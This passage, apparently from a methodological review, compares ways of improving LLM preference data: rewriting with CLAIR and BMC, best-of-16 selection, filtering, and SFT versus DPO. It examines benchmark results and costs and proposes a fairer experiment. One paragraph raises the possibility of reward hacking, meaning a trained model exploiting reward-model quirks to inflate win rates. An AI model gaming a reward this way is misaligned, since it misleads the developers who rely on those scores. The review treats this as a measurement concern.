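D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CLAIR and on their three comparison datasets: judged pairs of the model's own answers, judged pairs of other models' answers, and pairs in which an unrevised GPT-4 Turbo answer was preferred to the model's own. They used five training objectives on each dataset: DPO, APO-zero, APO-down, SFT on the preferred answers, and a paired version of KTO, another preference loss. They trained for 18 epochs in every run and saved a checkpoint after each epoch.

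Before this training, the model scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard and 40.5% on the August version, which has different questions. The table shows changes in percentage points for the most informative combinations. "Best" is the highest score among the 18 checkpoints and "mean" is their average score. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives the change in length-controlled win rate, averaged over the two checkpoints that did best on MixEval-Hard. The last column gives the change in answer length in characters.

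| Preferred answers and loss | June best | June mean | August best | August mean | AlpacaEval 2 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions, APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 | +5.08 | +520 |
| CLAIR revisions, DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 | +2.65 | +966 |
| CLAIR revisions, SFT | +0.95 | −1.63 | +2.70 | +0.92 | −0.47 | +6,108 |
| Own samples, DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 | +4.98 | +341 |
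| Own samples, APO-down | +3.65 | +1.60 | +4.25 | +3.06 | +7.63 | +386 |
| Other models' answers, DPO | +1.10 | −0.74 | +4.30 | +2.85 | +2.94 | −158 |
| Unrevised GPT-4 Turbo, DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 | −2.89 | +597 |
| Unrevised GPT-4 Turbo, SFT | +2.45 | +0.49 | +5.05 | +2.73 | +6.99 | +1,883 |

The gain of 7.65 points closes 45% of the gap between the model and GPT-4 Turbo. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues reported both figures in their preprint and in the 2025 journal version. No other combination of data and loss did as well on either version of MixEval-Hard.

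But that result used APO-zero. With plain DPO, the CLAIR pairs did worse than the model's own judged samples on the June questions, by 3.45 points at the best checkpoint and 2.24 on average. On the August questions, the two datasets tied. On AlpacaEval 2, training on the model's own samples gave almost twice the gain of training on the CLAIR pairs, and answer length grew about a third as much. Based on these figures, a developer who uses plain DPO has no reason to choose revisions over judgments.

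DPO was not the best loss for any of the four datasets, so one could argue for comparing each dataset under the loss that suits it best. CLAIR then leads on MixEval-Hard, where its highest means were 2.93 in June and 4.39 in August, compared with 1.60 and 3.06 for the model's own samples. The model's own samples gained less than 5 points in June under every loss. On AlpacaEval 2, they still lead CLAIR by 7.63 to 5.08. Choosing a loss after seeing the scores favours datasets that scored well by chance, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had predicted that APO-zero would suit CLAIR.

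Revising looks better in the comparison with unrevised GPT-4 Turbo answers, which keeps the prompts, the rejected answers and the stronger model the same. Under DPO, even the best of the 18 checkpoints trained on unrevised answers scored 5 points below the untrained model on the June version of the test, while the CLAIR pairs did little harm at worst and helped on the August version. Training on the CLAIR pairs scored at least 5 points higher than training on unrevised answers on both versions, whether one compares best checkpoints or means. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the contrast produced by revising is a major driver of performance.

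That conclusion holds for preference training, but the last row of the table shows that plain SFT on the unrevised GPT-4 Turbo answers beat DPO on the CLAIR pairs in June, matched it in August and gained more than twice as much on AlpacaEval 2. Revising made GPT-4 Turbo's text usable in a DPO pair, but a developer with the same access to the model could have trained directly on its answers and done at least as well. Only APO-zero on the CLAIR pairs clearly beat SFT, and only on MixEval-Hard.

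### Choosing among 18 checkpoints

The scores in the "best" columns are partly luck, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same questions they used to report its score. If 18 checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest score would on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. For CLAIR with APO-zero, the June scores have a standard deviation of 1.98, so chance alone could put the best checkpoint about 3.6 points above the mean, compared with the actual difference of 4.7.

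Early checkpoints have barely changed and late ones may have trained too long, so the mean understates what a developer would get by stopping at a sensible point. The true gain probably lies between the two numbers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran both versions of the test, so they could have estimated it by picking a checkpoint by its June score and reporting its August score.

The results also differ between the June and August versions of the benchmark. The same 18 checkpoints from DPO training on CLAIR pairs averaged 1.68 points below the starting model on the June version and 2.77 above it on the August version. With the model's own samples, the average gains were 0.56 and 2.71 points, so the advantage of those samples in June disappeared with the August questions. APO-zero on CLAIR pairs had the highest mean on both versions, so that result depends less on the choice of questions or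 checkpoint.

Each combination also seems to have had only one training run. The paper's standard deviations measure variation between checkpoints of the same run, so they don't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

### BMC with an ordinary DPO loss

Jiang and colleagues also trained with ordinary DPO on the edited pairs, to separate the effect of BMC's edits from the effect of its extra weight on changed tokens. They tuned each method separately and found that one epoch was best for all of them.

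| Test | DPO, original pairs | DPO, edited pairs | Full BMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, accuracy | 61.3% | 63.4% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 48.3% | 49.1% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 16.0% | 20.6% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 14.8% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 17.6% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 18.6% | 20.8% |
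| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 13.3% | 13.8% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 13.6% | 15.9% | 17.6% |

This is better evidence for rewriting with plain DPO than the CLAIR experiment. On question answering, edited pairs added 2.1 points. The original preferred answers were already correct reference solutions, so the edits can't have added much correct information. The gain more likely came from pairing each wrong answer with a closely matched corrected version.

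In the chat evaluations of Llama 3 8B, edited pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.6 points, but the raw win rate and the Arena-Hard score both fell slightly. The model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about a quarter shorter than after ordinary DPO. The judge preferred them about as often as before, so the large gain came from the correction for length. Saying the same thing in fewer words helps readers who want a quick answer, but the length-controlled win rate doesn't distinguish this from giving better advice. With Mistral 7B, edited pairs raised all three scores.

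Most of the method's gain in length-controlled score comes from editing. For Llama 3 8B, the edited pairs added 4.6 points, the new loss on the original pairs added 1.7, and the two together added 6.4.

Both sides of this comparison used the same number of pairs and training steps, but only one used answers edited by GPT-4. In the chat experiments, GPT-4 edited every rejected answer for that side, while the other side trained on the existing dataset. For question answering and mathematics, GPT-4 also identified model answers that were already good enough, and Jiang and colleagues removed those pairs from both sides, so the baseline benefited from GPT-4's filtering but not its editing. They didn't test whether the baseline would improve if GPT-4 wrote new answers or judged more samples for it.

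Two other results bear on cost. Jiang and colleagues varied the share of the data that GPT-4 modified. Results improved most between 0% and 20% and levelled off beyond 80%. Llama 3 70B Instruct, an open model, was nearly as good an editor as GPT-4. The full method's length-controlled win rate was 21.8% with Llama's edits and 22.4% with GPT-4's.

### Better answers through selection

Kim and colleagues tested whether replacing preferred answers with better ones helps, without editing any text. They began with the Tülu 3 8B SFT model and the UltraFeedback pairs. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and a reward model scored these along with the original preferred answer. The highest-scoring answer became the new preferred answer, while the rejected answer stayed the same. They call these steps "data-rewriting stages", but their results concern selecting answers rather than rewriting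 them.

Kim and colleagues compared two trained models by having each write eight answers to every prompt in a validation set. The model whose best answer got the higher reward won that prompt. After one round, the model trained on improved answers beat the model trained on the original pairs 52.7% of the time. For the second round, they sampled new answers from the improved model and trained it further. The resulting model beat plain DPO 58.6% of the time.

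The second figure compares a model trained for two rounds with one trained for only one, so the training budgets weren't equal. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues report the right control, a model trained for two rounds on the original pairs. The twice-improved model beat this control only 54.1% of the time, so about half of its apparent advantage over plain DPO disappears when both models train for the same number of rounds.

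The first-round gain, a win rate of 52.7%, is small enough for chance to matter. A true tie could produce a win rate anywhere from about 47% to 53% with 1,000 prompts, or about 48% to 52% with 2,000. The evaluation also used the same reward model that had picked the training answers, so learning that model's quirks would also raise the win rate. The result is therefore weak evidence that people would notice a difference.

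Results on other benchmarks are a reason for caution about the second round. The twice-improved model scored lower than plain DPO on instruction following (68.6% versus 76.2% on IFEval), school mathematics (77.0% versus 80.5%) and knowledge (61.6% versus 64.0% on MMLU). Kim and colleagues see no consistent evidence of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward model), but the drop of more than 7 points on IFEval seems too large to dismiss as a fluctuation. They don't report these scores for the two-round control, so the extra training may have caused the drops, rather than the improved answers.

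If the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve, selecting the best of 5 samples gives an answer that is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 16 is 1.77 above it, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. Going from 16 to 100 requires about six times as many samples and adds only 0.74 standard deviations. To match the best of 16, a rewriter has to improve an average draft by about 1.8 standard deviations, assuming that the reward model correctly picks the best sample.

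The bell curve is a poor guide when the model lacks a particular fact. If the model gives the right cooking time for an egg in one answer out of ten, at least one of 16 samples will be right 81% of the time, and selection works well. If it gives the right time in one answer out of a thousand, at least one of 16 samples will be right less than 2% of the time. A rewriter who knows the right time can correct the error at the same price in both cases. Rewriting should therefore have its largest advantage over selection on errors that the model makes almost every time.

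A developer who draws more samples must also choose which answer to reject. Kim and colleagues cite *Finding the Sweet Spot*, by Xiao and colleagues (2025), among studies that found better results with moderate gaps in quality between the preferred and rejected answers, though they also cite others that favour larger gaps. Under the bell curve, the best and worst of 16 samples are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and the best and worst of 100 are about 5 apart, so always pairing the two extremes widens the gap as the number of samples grows. If moderate gaps do work better, developers should use the extra samples to find a better preferred answer and pair it with a rejected answer that isn't the worst. A fair test of rewriting has to compare it with selection done this way, because the usual best-over-worst pairs may be too easy to beat.

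### Filtering and fine-tuning as rivals

Filtering doesn't require editing answers or getting new ones from a stronger source. Morimura and colleagues' method only compares each preferred answer with a new one from the model being trained, before every epoch. In their most realistic test, a quarter of the data was original answers from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset and the rest came from the SFT model, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. GPT-4o rated the model trained on filtered pairs better than the SFT model 62.8% of the time, compared with 54.3% for plain DPO. On the harmlessness dataset, the figures were 94.4% and 89.1%.

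In an earlier experiment, they came close to comparing filtering with improving the preferred answers. They built one dataset in which every preferred answer was the best of 16 samples, and another in which half the prompts had only the better of two. Filtering the mixed dataset produced a model about as good as the one plain DPO produced from the uniformly strong dataset. In that setting, discarding weak pairs helped about as much as replacing their preferred answers with better ones would have.

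This doesn't settle the question for rewriting. The models were small by current standards, and the improved answers were selected from their own samples, so they contained nothing the models couldn't already generate. Filtering also ran for up to twice as many epochs as plain DPO, although on a shrinking dataset. If the model is confidently wrong and the reward model doesn't detect the error, the filter may drop the pair that would have corrected it. Morimura and colleagues suggest replacing data, instead of only discarding it, as future work, but they don't compare the two.

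Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the rewrites is the other simple alternative to DPO. Both methods use the same rewrites, so they have equal access to the stronger model. On the CLAIR revisions, SFT and DPO had almost the same June scores, but DPO had better August scores and did better on AlpacaEval 2. SFT also made answers 6,108 characters longer on average, which suggests that some rambled or never properly ended. DPO was therefore a better use of these particular rewrites than SFT, and APO-zero was better than both.

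SFT did better relative to DPO in Pan and colleagues' experiments and in *Reflect* than in the CLAIR experiments, perhaps partly because of the starting models. Pan and colleagues' model had only been through SFT, and the *Reflect* model had to learn principles that it hardly followed without a prompt. In the CLAIR experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was already a finished chat model, and most of each revision repeated or closely followed its own answer, so it could learn little from imitating the revisions.

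SFT also takes less compute per example than DPO, since it processes one answer instead of two and needs no reference model. None of these studies compares the two methods at an equal budget, which would let SFT use the savings for more rewrites.

### What 30,000 rewrites cost

Figures from Jiang and colleagues show how much the choice of budget matters. Each chat edit used an average of 728 input tokens and 235 output tokens. At the GPT-4 prices they paid, $0.01 per thousand input tokens and $0.03 per thousand output tokens, one edit cost about 1.4 cents and all 61,135 cost an estimated $876. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO for one epoch on those pairs took about four and a half hours on four GPUs.

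The table scales this to 30,000 pairs. It assumes 235 tokens per sampled answer and 400 per prompt and answer together. It also assumes that a GPU costs $2 an hour, generates 2,500 tokens a second and scores 10,000 tokens a second with a reward model. For editing, it assumes an open model that costs $1 per million tokens and a human editor who is paid $20 an hour and takes five minutes per answer. These round numbers are illustrative, and a developer should replace them with current ones.

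| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of DPO on 30,000 pairs | 8.8 GPU-hours | $18 |
| Filtering before one epoch | 1.5 GPU-hours | $3 |
| Best of 16 samples per prompt | 18 GPU-hours | $36 |
| Edits by an open model | 29 million tokens | $29 |
| Edits by GPT-4 at the prices Jiang and colleagues paid | 29 million tokens | $430 |
| Edits by GPT-4 for a fifth of the pairs | 6 million tokens | $86 |
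| Edits by people | 2,500 hours | $50,000 |

With GPT-4 at those prices, editing costs about 24 times as much as the training run that uses the edits. Comparing methods at equal numbers of pairs and training steps therefore leaves out nearly all of the cost. For the same total of about $448, a developer could select the best of 16 samples for roughly 250,000 prompts and train on all of them, if that many useful prompts were available. Rewriting would then have to outperform a selection method that trains on eight times as much data.

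The conclusion depends on the editor's price. An open model at $1 per million tokens can edit all 30,000 answers for less than it costs to sample 16 answers to each prompt. Since Jiang and colleagues got nearly the same results from an open editor, cost is a weak argument against automatic rewriting, at least for short answers and edits that an open model can make, though it is still a strong argument against having people edit everything.

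Longer training also reduces the relative cost of rewriting. Jiang and colleagues trained for one epoch, Kim and colleagues for three and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues for 18. At 18 epochs, training in the example costs about $318, not far below the price of the GPT-4 edits. CLAIR's edits would cost more than those in the example because its reviser's reasoning tokens also cost money.

A reasonable compromise is to edit only the preferred answers that the cheap filter identifies as worse than the model's own. The large gain from modifying the first 20% of the data makes this promising, but Jiang and colleagues don't report choosing that portion by quality, so it is unknown how much doing so would add.

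### A test that would settle more

The missing experiment would give every method the same prompts, number of training steps and access to the rewriting model. One group of models would train on the draft paired with its rewrite. A second would train on the model's own samples, with the rewriting model as judge. A third would use the rewriting model's own answers, written without seeing the draft, and a fourth would use SFT on the rewrites. The experiment should cap the tokens each method may request from the rewriting model, since a judgment can be much shorter than a rewrite.

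Another group should train on placebo rewrites, which rephrase each draft in the rewriter's style without correcting anything. A placebo rewrite of the egg answer would add the praise and the bullets but leave "three minutes" unchanged. If the placebo raised win rates as much as real rewrites did, the gain would come from style. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also propose making several versions of the CLAIR dataset with increasingly heavy revisions, which would show how much editing is worthwhile.

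Each method needs the same number of tuning trials, and these should include the choice of loss, because CLAIR's ranking changed between DPO and APO-zero. The researchers should choose checkpoints before the final test, using a separate set of questions, and repeat each training run several times. To compare the methods at equal budgets as well, they could add a selection group whose sampling budget matches the rewriting group's editing budget.

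People should judge the final answers without knowing which model wrote them and without having seen the rewriting instructions. A judge who has read that answers should be clear and engaging may favour the model that learned from those instructions. In the CLAIR experiment, the judge that labelled the model's own samples received a prompt comparable to the reviser's. That was sensible for comparing two kinds of training data, but the final test should use an independent standard.

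Such a test is affordable if the effect is reasonably large. If people prefer one model's answers 55% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 780 comparisons without ties. At three minutes each and $20 an hour, that costs about $780. Detecting a preference as small as the 52.7% in Kim and colleagues' first round would take about 2,700 comparisons. Even that costs far less than having people write 30,000 edits before knowing whether the edits help.
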